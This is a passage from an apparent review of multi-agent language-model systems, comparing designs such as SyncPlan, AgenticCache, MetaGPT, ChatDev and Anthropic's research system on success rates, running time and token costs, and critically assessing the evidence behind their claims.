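They also switched off parts of six systems, all of which used models from the GPT-4 period or earlier. Removing communication made no significant difference. Removing memory multiplied the number of steps by 1.61 and cut the success rate by 27.7%. Removing reflection, the module that checks whether an action had the intended result, had the largest effect. The systems needed 1.88 times as many steps and their success rate fell by 33.3%, although reflection took only 8.61% of the running time. On this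 evidence, a designer who can add one model call per step should use it to check the last action rather than to send a message.

When Wan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, individual calls were generally faster, but tasks took longer because the worse plans needed more steps.

Success and model use changed differently in the two kinds of team as agents were added. In MindAgent, which has a central planner, calls and tokens rose in proportion to the number of agents, but the success rate dropped sharply. In the decentralized systems CoELA and COMBO, success improved at first and then declined, while calls and tokens grew with the square of the number of agents. MindAgent plays different games from the other two, so these results show how each system scales but not which design is better at a given size.

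### SyncPlan: one call for a whole plan

Chen and colleagues' central planner calls the model again before every step. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of those calls by having a central coordinator write a long chain of actions for every agent at once. The paper tests this on video game characters. The difficulty with such a plan is that agents work at different speeds and the situation changes while they work.

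Each step in a chain is either an action or a wait. An agent can wait for a teammate to start or finish a step, or for something in the environment to reach a given condition. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make onion soup, the first cook's chain might be to put three onions in the pot, and the second's to fetch a dish, wait until the soup is ready, and serve it. If both cooks need the same narrow passage, the second can also wait until the first has finished the step that uses it.

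An ordinary program runs the chains and tracks each agent's current step. A wait stops only the agent that is waiting. It replaces a message such as "I've finished with the pot", which would require a model call and which the other cook could misunderstand.

Waits can also leave agents stuck. If two cooks are waiting for each other, neither will move again. The program therefore records who is waiting for whom. Before it adds a wait by agent i for agent j, it follows the existing waits from j. If they lead back to i, the new wait would close a circle, so the program requests a new plan from the coordinator. This check doesn't catch a cook waiting for soup that will never be ready, because that wait doesn't involve a circle of agents.

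The last part, the staleness detector, looks for changes that have made the plan wrong. It is a neural network with about 745,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than the language model, so it can run at every frame of the game. It takes as input the objects and characters that the remaining steps depend on, their current state, and how that state has changed over the last three frames. It outputs the probability that the plan needs replacing, and the coordinator writes a new plan when that probability is above 0.7. In validation, the detector caught 99% of the changes that invalidated a plan, and about 27% of its alarms were false. That balance is sensible because a missed change can make the team fail the task, while a false alarm adds only one model call.

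The coordinator is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. You et al. first trained it on examples of good plans, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded plans that worked when the characters carried them out and gave deadlocks the largest penalty.

### How well SyncPlan works

A study by You and colleagues ran Overcooked both normally and with scripted disturbances, on three kitchen layouts. In the disturbances, a cook dropped an onion, onions scattered from the pot, or a cook was suddenly moved elsewhere. The table gives success rates and running times for SyncPlan, for the most successful competing language-model system in each setting, and for PBT, a conventional reinforcement-learning method trained specifically for the game.

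| Overcooked setting | SyncPlan | Best other language-model system | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.1%, 4.9 s | DPT-Agent: 91.3%, 38 min | 92.0%, 0.2 s |
| Disturbed, Coordination layout | 93.0%, 8.2 s | DPT-Agent: 71.5%, 53 min | 88.7%, 0.3 s |
| Disturbed, Ring layout | 88.3%, 8.8 s | A-ToM: 76.0%, 6.5 h | 96.2%, 0.3 s |
| Disturbed, Symmetric layout | 100%, 4.3 s | DPT-Agent: 96.3%, 1.15 h | 98.1%, 0.2 s |

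SyncPlan's average lead over the other language-model systems in this table is 10.6 percentage points, less than the 12.2 that You and colleagues state. Their claim that SyncPlan needs less than 0.05% of its competitors' running time is true only of A-ToM and Collab, which take hours. In the normal kitchen, SyncPlan was more than 150 times faster than ProAgent, the fastest competitor that uses a language model, which took 12.7 minutes. PBT was about 20 times faster than SyncPlan and did better on the Ring layout.

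Most of the time saving comes from SyncPlan's design rather than from training its coordinator. With an untrained coordinator, SyncPlan took between 11 and 25 seconds. The design's effect on success varied by layout. On the disturbed Coordination layout, the untrained version reached 88.4% success, far ahead of DPT-Agent, but on the Ring layout it reached 76.5%, about the same as A-ToM.

Training mattered more in Honor of Kings, a game between two teams of five, where the coordinator directs up to five heroes to eliminate a chosen opponent. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the coordinator, SyncPlan succeeded in 72.1% of trials and DPT-Agent in 68.7%, a difference well within random variation. SyncPlan ran about three times faster than DPT-Agent but took roughly seven times as long as live play allows. The small trained coordinator succeeded in 86.3% of trials and was fast enough for live play.

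You et al. report running times but not the number of model calls. In the normal kitchen, removing the staleness detector changed nothing, so one call per episode must have been enough, apart from any deadlocks. In the disturbed kitchen, removing it lowered the success rate from 94.1% to 82.3%. Replanning on a fixed schedule succeeded only 23.5% of the time, because new plans kept interrupting half-finished ones.

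In the kitchen tests, You and colleagues used the same kinds of disturbance that they had trained the detector on, so the results don't show that it would recognize an unfamiliar one. Honor of Kings is a better test because its surprises come from the other characters rather than a script. There the detector raised success from 71.4% to 86.3%, though each figure has a margin of error of several points.

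### Planning while acting

Agents can also save time by planning while they act. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent two processes that run side by side. One repeatedly calls the model for the best next action and stores only the latest answer. The other carries out the current action, then starts the stored one. A new action that the model marks as urgent, for instance because the agent is badly hurt, can interrupt the current one.

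If action k takes Pₖ seconds to plan and Aₖ seconds to carry out, an agent that alternates between the two needs the sum of all the Pₖ and Aₖ. With overlap and no interruptions, n actions take

P₁ + Σ max(Pₖ, Aₖ₋₁) + Aₙ,

where the sum runs from k = 2 to n. Ten actions that each take 5 seconds to plan and 60 to carry out need 650 seconds in turn and 605 with overlap, a saving of 7%. If planning and acting both take 5 seconds, the time falls from 100 seconds to 55. Overlap can never save more than half, and it comes close to that only when planning and acting take about equally long.

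Li and colleagues consider the shorter running time a secondary benefit and care more about quick reactions. In their tests, teams that planned while acting had a clear advantage in combat over teams that alternated between the two, which they attribute mainly to the interruptions.

They also compared three agents with one, this time with overlap in both cases. Three agents made a set of diamond armor in 13.7 minutes on average, and one agent took 28.3. For a set of iron tools, the times were much closer, at 7.8 and 8.5 minutes, because most steps depend on earlier ones. Over all eight collection tasks, the three agents needed 64% of the single agent's time, so their combined working time was nearly twice as long. Adding agents helped more in combat. Three agents never beat the Ender Dragon, the game's hardest opponent, while ten won 11 of 12 fights and twenty won all 12.

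Much of the performance on the collection tasks comes from ordinary code. When an agent asks for a diamond, a library of skills identifies that it first needs an iron pickaxe, which in turn requires iron, stone and wood. Without this part of the library, a single agent could make wooden tools but never stone ones.

Li and colleagues describe token use as growing roughly linearly with the number of agents, but they measured a single planning step by one agent. Each agent reads as many recent messages as there are agents in the team. When the team doubles, twice as many agents each read twice as many messages, so the total number of tokens used to read messages grows with the square of the team's size.

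### Reusing plans

Planning in parallel hides the delay from model calls but doesn't eliminate the calls. *AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) avoids many of them by exploiting the repetition in household tasks. In GPT-5's runs, the next plan after grasping an object was to put it in a container 59.7% of the time.

Each agent keeps a small table of which plan tends to follow which. When it finishes a plan, it discards candidates that don't fit the situation, such as those that have only occurred later in a task. It then scores the rest by multiplying how often each has followed the last plan by how often the language model has confirmed it. The agent starts the highest-scoring plan immediately while a model call checks the choice in the background. If the model returns a different plan, the agent switches to it and corrects the table. The agent waits for the model only when the table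 has no candidate.

Kim, Wu and Tambe compared this with a version of Li and colleagues' method and with agents that stop to plan before each action. The table shows the results with GPT-5. Hours and tokens are totals for all test episodes.

| Task | Stop to plan | Plan while acting | AgenticCache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport (two agents) | 90%, 41.3 h, 5.8M tokens | 89%, 43.7 h, 10.4M | 89%, 22.3 h, 4.1M |
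| Cooking (two agents) | 94%, 12.9 h, 3.3M | 100%, 14.7 h, 6.2M | 100%, 1.8 h, 0.7M |
| Puzzle assembly (four agents) | 100%, 7.9 h, 2.3M | 0%, 15.8 h, 10.8M | 100%, 1.1 h, 0.7M |
| Household transport (five agents) | 97%, 3.4 h, 3.0M | 97%, 3.0 h, 4.6M | 100%, 1.6 h, 1.9M |

Planning while acting used more tokens on every task and saved time on only one. Another agent had often changed the situation by the time a plan was ready, and this was disastrous on the puzzle. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Li and colleagues, because a rival group adapted their method to tasks without the long automated skills that give the model time to plan.

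Across these tasks and three sizes of GPT-5, AgenticCache cut running time by 65% and tokens by 50% on average. Kim, Wu and Tambe also report that success rose by an average of 22 percentage points, but two-thirds of that gain came from the two smaller models on the puzzle. The full GPT-5 gained less than two points on average. The smaller models also started with tables filled from successful GPT-5 runs, so their results partly reflect its skill. Even when the table started empty, AgenticCache cut GPT-5's running time on longer transport tasks from 11.6 hours to 6.2, though the success rate fell from 82.2% to 80.6%.

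Reused plans fail when events depart from the usual pattern. An agent may go to grasp an object that its partner has already taken, or two agents may try to use the same cutting board. On the transport task, a fixed table with no corrections from the model succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the full system. Even with corrections, an agent can spend several steps on the wrong plan before the model's answer arrives.

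### What a central planner has to know

A central planner also needs current information, which it may not have in a real building. In *IndoorR2X* (2026), a planner running on GPT-4.1 directs robots using data from networked sensors. When the sensor data arrived without delay, three robots succeeded 92% of the time. With the longest delay tested, success fell to 87%, the robots traveled 101 meters instead of 88, and the planner used 16% more tokens. Missing detections mostly added travel. False reports did more harm because they could lead to mistakes the robots couldn't recover from.

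The planner's mistakes also affect every robot. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a case in which the central planner of another system, COHERENT, misjudged the team's progress and left all the robots idle while an object was still missing. If each robot had made its own plans, one wrong estimate might not have stopped the others. DynaHMRC is itself a decentralized system, and its developers found that it kept working well as teams grew, while COHERENT got worse. Each model call in DynaHMRC also had a shorter input, although that alone doesn't lower the cost of the whole task.

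A central planner still looks like the better choice for very small teams. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) found central planning more efficient for two agents in the driving simulator CARLA, because one model could account for both agents' movements as it planned. Separate planners needed extra communication and replanning, but the gap narrowed as tasks became more complex.

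Newer models have probably raised the team size at which central planning breaks down. The largest context windows are now more than a hundred times longer than the one Chen and colleagues had, so a description of 32 robots would fill only a small part of one. But finding a good joint plan for 32 robots is harder than processing their description, and the recent tests are too small to show whether newer models can do it. In IndoorR2X, success held steady only up to five robots.

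*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) argues that centralized and decentralized teams need to be compared when networks degrade and robots drop out, because these failures are unavoidable in practice. A robot with its own model could keep working alone after losing its connection, while one that relies on a central planner would stop after finishing its last instructions.

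## Simulated software companies with fixed roles

MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems from 2023, divide the work by profession, whereas in most of the robot teams any robot could do any job and the agents only had to decide which one would do it. Each system simulates a small software company whose agents have job titles, and takes a request as short as "Create a snake game" through design, coding and testing. Both are open source and easy to rerun, so much of the later evidence about fixed roles comes from them.

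### One program on MetaGPT's assembly line

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer. The agents work in a fixed order, and each writes a document in a set format for the next. In the paper's example, a user asks for a Python program for drawing images.

The product manager first writes a requirements document listing goals, users' wishes, competing products and required features. The architect uses it to write a design that names the software libraries, lists the files, and specifies what each file contains and how the parts call one another. The project manager turns each file into a task, so the engineer receives a file name and some function definitions and only has to fill in the functions. One of the files in the example, color_picker.py, creates a button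 for choosing a color. The QA engineer writes small tests for the finished code, such as one that checks that the color starts out black, and looks for bugs.

Each agent posts its documents to a shared pool and subscribes to the kinds it needs, so the architect can read the requirements and skip the test reports. An agent starts work once everything it depends on has arrived. The engineer runs its own code, checks any errors against the requirements and design, and tries again up to three times.

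The printed documents show how an error could pass from one role to the next. The user wanted a drawing program, but the requirements document describes a "color meter" that displays the color values under the mouse. The architect designed a color meter and wrote, under the heading for anything unclear, "The requirement is clear to me." This may be a mix-up in assembling the example, since it ends with a picture of a working drawing program. Still, an architect that reads only the requirements document cannot notice that it describes the wrong product.

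### ChatDev's conversations in pairs

*Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023) describes ChatDev, whose agents talk instead. ChatDev breaks development into a chain of short chats between two agents, in which one gives instructions and the other carries them out or objects. When a user asks for the board game Gomoku, the chief executive and the chief product officer first agree on what kind of program to make. The chief executive and the chief technology officer then choose a programming language. The technology officer has a programmer write the code, and an art designer works with the programmer on the graphics.

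Next, a reviewer reads the code and suggests changes, and the programmer revises it, for up to five rounds. A tester then runs the game and explains any errors to the programmer, again up to five times. The last two pairs of agents write the installation instructions and the user manual. The agents keep their decisions and the latest version of the code in memory, and drop earlier versions.

When an agent gave the programmer a vague instruction, such as to implement all the missing functions, the programmer sometimes invented unnecessary work. Qian and colleagues therefore had the two agents briefly swap roles, so that the agent giving the instruction could first ask which functions were missing and then make the instruction precise. Some pairs also kept thanking each other after they had agreed.

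### What the two companies cost in 2023

Hong and colleagues ran both systems on seven small programs and had people rate how well the results worked, from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless). The table shows their figures alongside the averages that Qian and colleagues reported for ChatDev on 70 other programs.

| Average per program | ChatDev (Qian and colleagues) | ChatDev (Hong and colleagues) | MetaGPT (Hong and colleagues) |
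|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 48,470 | 19,292 | 31,255 |
| Time | 410 s | 762 s | 541 s |
| Lines of code | 132 | 78 | 251 |
| Rating, 1 to 4 | not rated | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Corrections by a person | not counted | 2.5 | 0.83 |

The two token counts for ChatDev differ by a factor of 2.5, so comparisons between columns are rough. ChatDev cost $0.30 per program, nearly half of it for pictures. A version of MetaGPT that didn't run the code it wrote averaged $1.12 per program over 70 programs. MetaGPT wrote a snake game in just under ten minutes for $1.09. It used fewer tokens than Qian and colleagues counted for ChatDev but cost more, because it ran on GPT-4 and ChatDev ran on the much cheaper GPT-3.5.

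Hong and colleagues also removed roles from MetaGPT on two tasks. An engineer alone cost $0.92 per program and scored 1.0, a complete failure. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the cost by half to $1.39 and the score to 4.0. The architect seems to have mattered most, since the other three roles scored only 2.0 without it. This is the best direct evidence for fixed roles in either paper, but it covers very few tasks. It also doesn't separate the effect of the roles from the effect of the documents they write. A single agent that wrote its own requirements and design before coding might have done as well for the same money, but Hong and colleagues didn't test one.

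MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The researchers compare this with OpenAI's figure of 67% for GPT-4 alone, but in their own runs GPT-4 alone solved 81.2% once a simple script extracted the code from its answers. Letting the engineer run its code added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, so without that step the team would have solved about 81.7%. Nearly all of the team's lead over the 81.2% baseline therefore came from running the code rather than from dividing the work into roles. HumanEval is a limited test of roles, though, because each problem requires only a single function, which leaves an architect little to do.

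### Where the tokens go

In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) ran ChatDev on a much stronger model, GPT-5, to write 30 programs ranging from a Fibonacci calculator to a chess game. They logged every model call, then assigned ChatDev's internal phases to ordinary stages of development.

| Stage | Programs that used it | Share of tokens in those programs | Input share within the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
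| Design | 30 | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Coding | 30 | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Code completion | 6 | 26.8% | 47.7% |
| Code review | 30 | 59.4% | 51.4% |
| Testing | 12 | 10.3% | 60.8% |
| Documentation | 30 | 20.1% | 80.2% |

Review took almost seven times as many tokens as writing the code, because each round of review handles the whole program several times. Suppose the program is 3,000 tokens long. The reviewer reads it and writes 300 tokens of comments. The programmer then reads the program and the comments, 3,300 tokens in all, and writes out the full 3,000-token program again with corrections. That is 9,600 tokens for one round and 28,800 for three, even if each round changes only a few lines. About two-thirds of the tokens in this example are input. In the measured reviews, the share was 68%, excluding GPT-5's reasoning tokens.

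Over all stages, input made up 53.9% of the tokens, output 24.4% and reasoning 21.6%. Salim and Khatoonabadi see the two-to-one ratio of input to output as evidence of a "communication tax" on teams that converse. The ratio alone isn't enough to show this, because single coding agents also reread their history, as *FlowPlan* (2026) notes. The single agent in the opening example of 100 steps reads more than 270 tokens for each one it writes, so ChatDev rereads very little by comparison. To measure how many tokens conversation adds, the researchers would have needed to compare ChatDev with a single agent writing the same 30 programs.

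At the September 2026 prices of GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning charged as output and no caching, input tokens would account for only about a fifth of ChatDev's bill. Review would still account for roughly 60% of the bill, because the programmer keeps rewriting so much code. An agent that edits only the lines that need changing avoids much of that cost, whether or not a separate reviewer asked for the change.

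Salim and Khatoonabadi counted tokens without grading the programs, so their measurements leave open how much the reviews improved the code.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected complete logs of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. The runs included programming, mathematics and general office-style tasks. Experts read 150 of the logs, grouped the problems they saw, and revised their definitions until independent readers mostly gave the same labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model then applied the definitions to the full collection. It agreed less closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.77.

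The result is a taxonomy, MAST, of 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures labeled.

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Ignoring a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
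| Between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

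In a failure of specification, the researchers asked ChatDev for the word game Wordle, with a new five-letter word every day. ChatDev wrote a game with a fixed list of words, and did so again when the researchers explicitly ruled out a fixed list. In a failure between agents, a system's supervisor told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. That agent had read that the app required a phone number but didn't tell the supervisor, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. In a failure of verification, ChatDev's agents approved a chess program after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. They hadn't tested it against the rules of chess, and it had bugs when people played it.

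ChatDev got only 25.0% of a set of small programs right in these tests. Qian and colleagues had reported that 87% of its programs ran without trouble, but a program that runs may still not do what was asked.

Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes. The first clarified the role instructions to give the senior agent in each chat the final say, and it raised the success rate from 25% to 34.4%. The second sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it had passed every review, and it raised the rate to 40.6%. The percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the difference between the two fixes could easily be chance. Even the second fix left most of the programs wrong, and it adds cycles to the stage that already uses the most tokens.

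The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as an account of what teams do worse than single agents. A single agent can also repeat steps, misread the task, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. Withholding information and ignoring another agent, which require a team, make up less than 3% of the failures. The frequencies also depend on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that step repetition, lost history and restarted conversations require a shared process and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. The automatic labels also deserve some caution, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges given the same final answers can disagree about why a team failed.

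### Whether the roles are worth keeping

Written handoffs seem to prevent some errors. With both systems running GPT-4o, Cemri and colleagues found over 60% fewer system design failures and failures between agents in MetaGPT than in ChatDev. But MetaGPT had about one and a half times as many verification failures, plausibly because ChatDev gives more of its process to reviewing and testing. Those steps also use the most tokens.

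A tidy document can also make an error harder to catch. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem among agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case study, agents in a sequential pipeline passed on weak evidence, and later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether it had any substance. A finished document may leave out its author's doubts and rejected options, which a single agent would still have in its context.

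Fixed roles don't save much time in return, because nearly every role has to wait for the one before it. Only the engineers' separate files could be written in parallel, and splitting work into independent parts doesn't require fixed roles.

Some of the original reasons for using roles depended on the limits of 2023 models and no longer apply. Half of the ChatDev programs that didn't run failed because the code exceeded GPT-3.5's length limit. Unfinished functions were the most common complaint from ChatDev's reviewers, at 35%. With GPT-5, only 6 of 30 programs needed the stage that fills in unfinished code. The MAST traces come from GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models of that period, so their failure rates are also out of date. Review still uses extra tokens, because even a stronger reviewer has to read the program.

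On HumanEval, almost all of MetaGPT's lead came from comparing it with a single model that answers once, rather than with a single agent that can run its code and fix it. For this reason, care is also needed with the conclusion of *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a literature review, that teams write better code than single models.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes many systems that still assign roles, though the agents now work together largely through shared code and the results of running it. Other coding teams have dropped fixed job titles. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a practitioner case study, describes a mixed arrangement at a company with an existing codebase. One agent analyzes the product, another writes specifications, and two more split the programming into core and noncore work. A human engineer coordinates all four and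 so can catch mistakes such as building a color meter instead of a drawing program.

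## Anthropic's research system and the dispute over equal budgets

In the research feature that Anthropic built for its Claude models, a lead agent decides for each question how many helpers to create and what each should look for, whereas MetaGPT and ChatDev use the same job titles for every program they write. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, reports that this team did far better than a single agent. The same week, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Much of the dispute since has been about whether teams do better because they divide the work or because they use more tokens.

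### One question on its way through the system

Anthropic's example is a request for all the board members of the roughly 70 companies in the S&P 500's information technology sector. The lead agent works out a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the context window in 2025 held 200,000 tokens and the program cut off anything beyond that. The lead agent then creates several subagents and gives each one a share of the companies.

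Each subagent searches the web in its own context, checks what is still missing after each result, and sends the lead a condensed list of findings. If the combined lists have gaps, the lead creates more subagents or changes its plan. Once the lead has enough information, it writes the answer alone, and a separate citation agent matches the claims to their sources. Kim and colleagues call this kind of team centralized.

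The subagents' results depend heavily on how the lead describes each task. Anthropic says every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in his blog post *Anthropic* (2025). For the board question, the lead might instruct a subagent to list the current directors of 15 named companies, with a link for each name. It might also specify the companies' own websites and latest filings as the main sources, and exclude executives who don't sit on the board.

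Early versions of the lead agent gave subagents much shorter instructions. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of what happened when the instruction was "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Other early agents created 50 subagents for a simple question or distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic fixed these problems mainly by rewriting the agents' prompts.

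### What Anthropic's figures compare

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, so the score could have risen from 20% to 38%, for example, or from 50% to 95%. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that a language model graded the answers on factual accuracy, source quality and tool use. Better models can't explain the gain, because the subagents ran on a weaker model than the single agent did, but the use of more tokens might.

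Anthropic found that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The 15-fold figure compares a team with a chat, not with a single agent doing the same research. Dividing 15 by 4 suggests that a team uses about 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent, but this is a rough estimate because people may well give the team harder questions.

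Anthropic also analyzed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. The company concluded that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". But the correlation with token use doesn't show whether a single agent could have used the same number of tokens equally well. Anthropic argues that a single agent's context fills up before it can use that many.

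The team also saves time. The lead starts three to five subagents in parallel, and each calls three or more tools in parallel. According to the passages Willison quotes, these two changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. A single agent can also call several tools at once, so part of that saving doesn't require a team.

### Cognition's objection

Cognition co-founder Walden Yan wrote "Don't Build Multi-Agents" about coding. In Yan's example, a lead agent splits the job of cloning the mobile game Flappy Bird between two subagents. As retold in My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work*, one subagent builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., the other builds a bird that doesn't match it, and the lead has to reconcile the two.

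Showing both subagents the whole task also fails, though less visibly, as Floyd notes in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*. Both subagents now know that they are making Flappy Bird, but each still has to choose a drawing style without seeing the other's choice. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." People leave such decisions out of task descriptions because they don't notice making them.

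According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, the other principle is to share full agent traces (everything an agent has read and done) instead of individual messages. Taken literally, this removes most of the reason for having subagents, since each would have to read everything the others had read, and Yan accepts that consequence. Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* describes the alternative as one continuous agent that compresses its history on long jobs.

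Yan's examples are thought experiments without measurements, but the post also draws on practice. According to passages quoted in *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, some earlier coding tools had a large model describe an edit and a small model carry it out. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description, so a single model now usually does both.

### Reading and writing

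LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, replied that the two posts largely agree, because reading is easier to divide than writing. The lead agent can compare findings from two subagents that read different pages about a company, but if two subagents write halves of a program on different assumptions, someone has to rewrite one half. Anthropic's design follows this rule, since many agents search but only one writes the answer. Anthropic also warned in its post that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

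The distinction is useful, although it rests on a comparison of two products, not an experiment. Reading also involves implicit decisions. In the semiconductor example, a subagent that settles on the 2021 crisis has chosen one interpretation of the question. The harm is usually smaller, because duplicated searches waste only tokens and the lead can request another search for anything it has identified as missing. But if a subagent reads a page and leaves out the one sentence that mattered, the lead cannot detect the omission.

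Cognition partly changed its position in April 2026, announcing that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways (Cognition, 2026). ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes the new rule as having one agent write the code while others review it or give advice on hard parts. According to the blog gu-log, the reviewer starts with a clean context and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change. Starting with a clean context seems to conflict with the advice to share full traces, but a reviewer that hasn't read the writing agent's reasoning may be more likely to question it.

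### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put Yan's worry about lost context into mathematical form. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team would pass on. If the messages depend only on that context, then M = g(C), where g may include some randomness. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

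I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Summarizing a text can't add information about the answer.

Suppose a question has four equally likely answers. The context identifies the correct one, so it carries two bits of information about the answer. A subagent's message rules out only two of the four, so it carries one bit. An agent that reads the context can always answer correctly, but even the most capable agent will be wrong half the time if it reads only the message.

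An agent with the full context could write the team's messages itself and then answer from them as the team would. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than the team's, or Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

That statement applies to the best possible reader, but real models overlook information in long contexts. Tran and Kiela therefore replace C with a degraded version, C̃, which stands for what the model effectively takes in. The theorem shows that I(Y; C̃) falls as the degradation gets worse, but not whether it is larger or smaller than I(Y; M). A team can do better if its messages preserve more information than a single agent manages to use. The inequality also ignores the work of reasoning. The best move in chess is hard to find even though the rules contain all the information needed to find it.

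### Equal thinking budgets

To test the prediction, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. They used multi-hop questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Multi-hop questions require several facts in sequence, such as a question about the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a certain product. From MuSiQue, they used only the questions that need four facts. The models had no documents or tools, so they answered from memory.

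The researchers compared the single agent with five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner lists the steps, workers carry them out in turn, each with an equal share of the budget, and a last agent assembles the answer. In another, the workers solve separate subtasks in parallel. In a third, two solvers, a fact extractor, and a skeptic work in parallel. In a debate, two agents answer and then criticize each other's answers. In an ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both collections and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

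| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
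| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the highest average, but its lead over the best team shrinks from three points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. The budgets are upper limits, and teams use more of them than the single agent does. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, a single Qwen3 agent used 1,307 thinking tokens and got 26.3% right, while the team with parallel roles used 4,850 and got 27.1% right. So the teams mostly caught up by using several times as many thinking tokens.

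The teams' large lead at 100 tokens is also misleading. Tran and Kiela set that row aside because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. Gemini didn't keep to the limit anyway, since Google treats the budget as a guide. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the single agent used a reported 84 thinking tokens and the sequential team used 281, and the team scored far higher (65.4% against 36.8%). The reported counts are themselves unreliable. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at the highest budget on MuSiQue, the single agent's reported average was 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible text came to only about 359.

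On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget, contrary to the paper's title. At 10,000 tokens, debate scored 45.8%, compared with 42.8% for the single agent and 43.6% for a version that Tran and Kiela prompted to consider several interpretations first. They write that above the lowest budget, a single agent was always the best system or statistically tied with it, but at 10,000 tokens debate's confidence interval doesn't overlap with either single agent's. Debate again used much more of its budget, with 6,615 reported thinking tokens compared with the single agent's 1,522. Because the budget is only an upper limit, the results don't show whether the single agent would have done better if it had used another 5,000 tokens.

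The gap between single agents and teams is also smaller with newer models. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team. For sequential teams, at least, it is safer to conclude that they do no better than a single agent, rather than that they do worse.

### Where answers got lost

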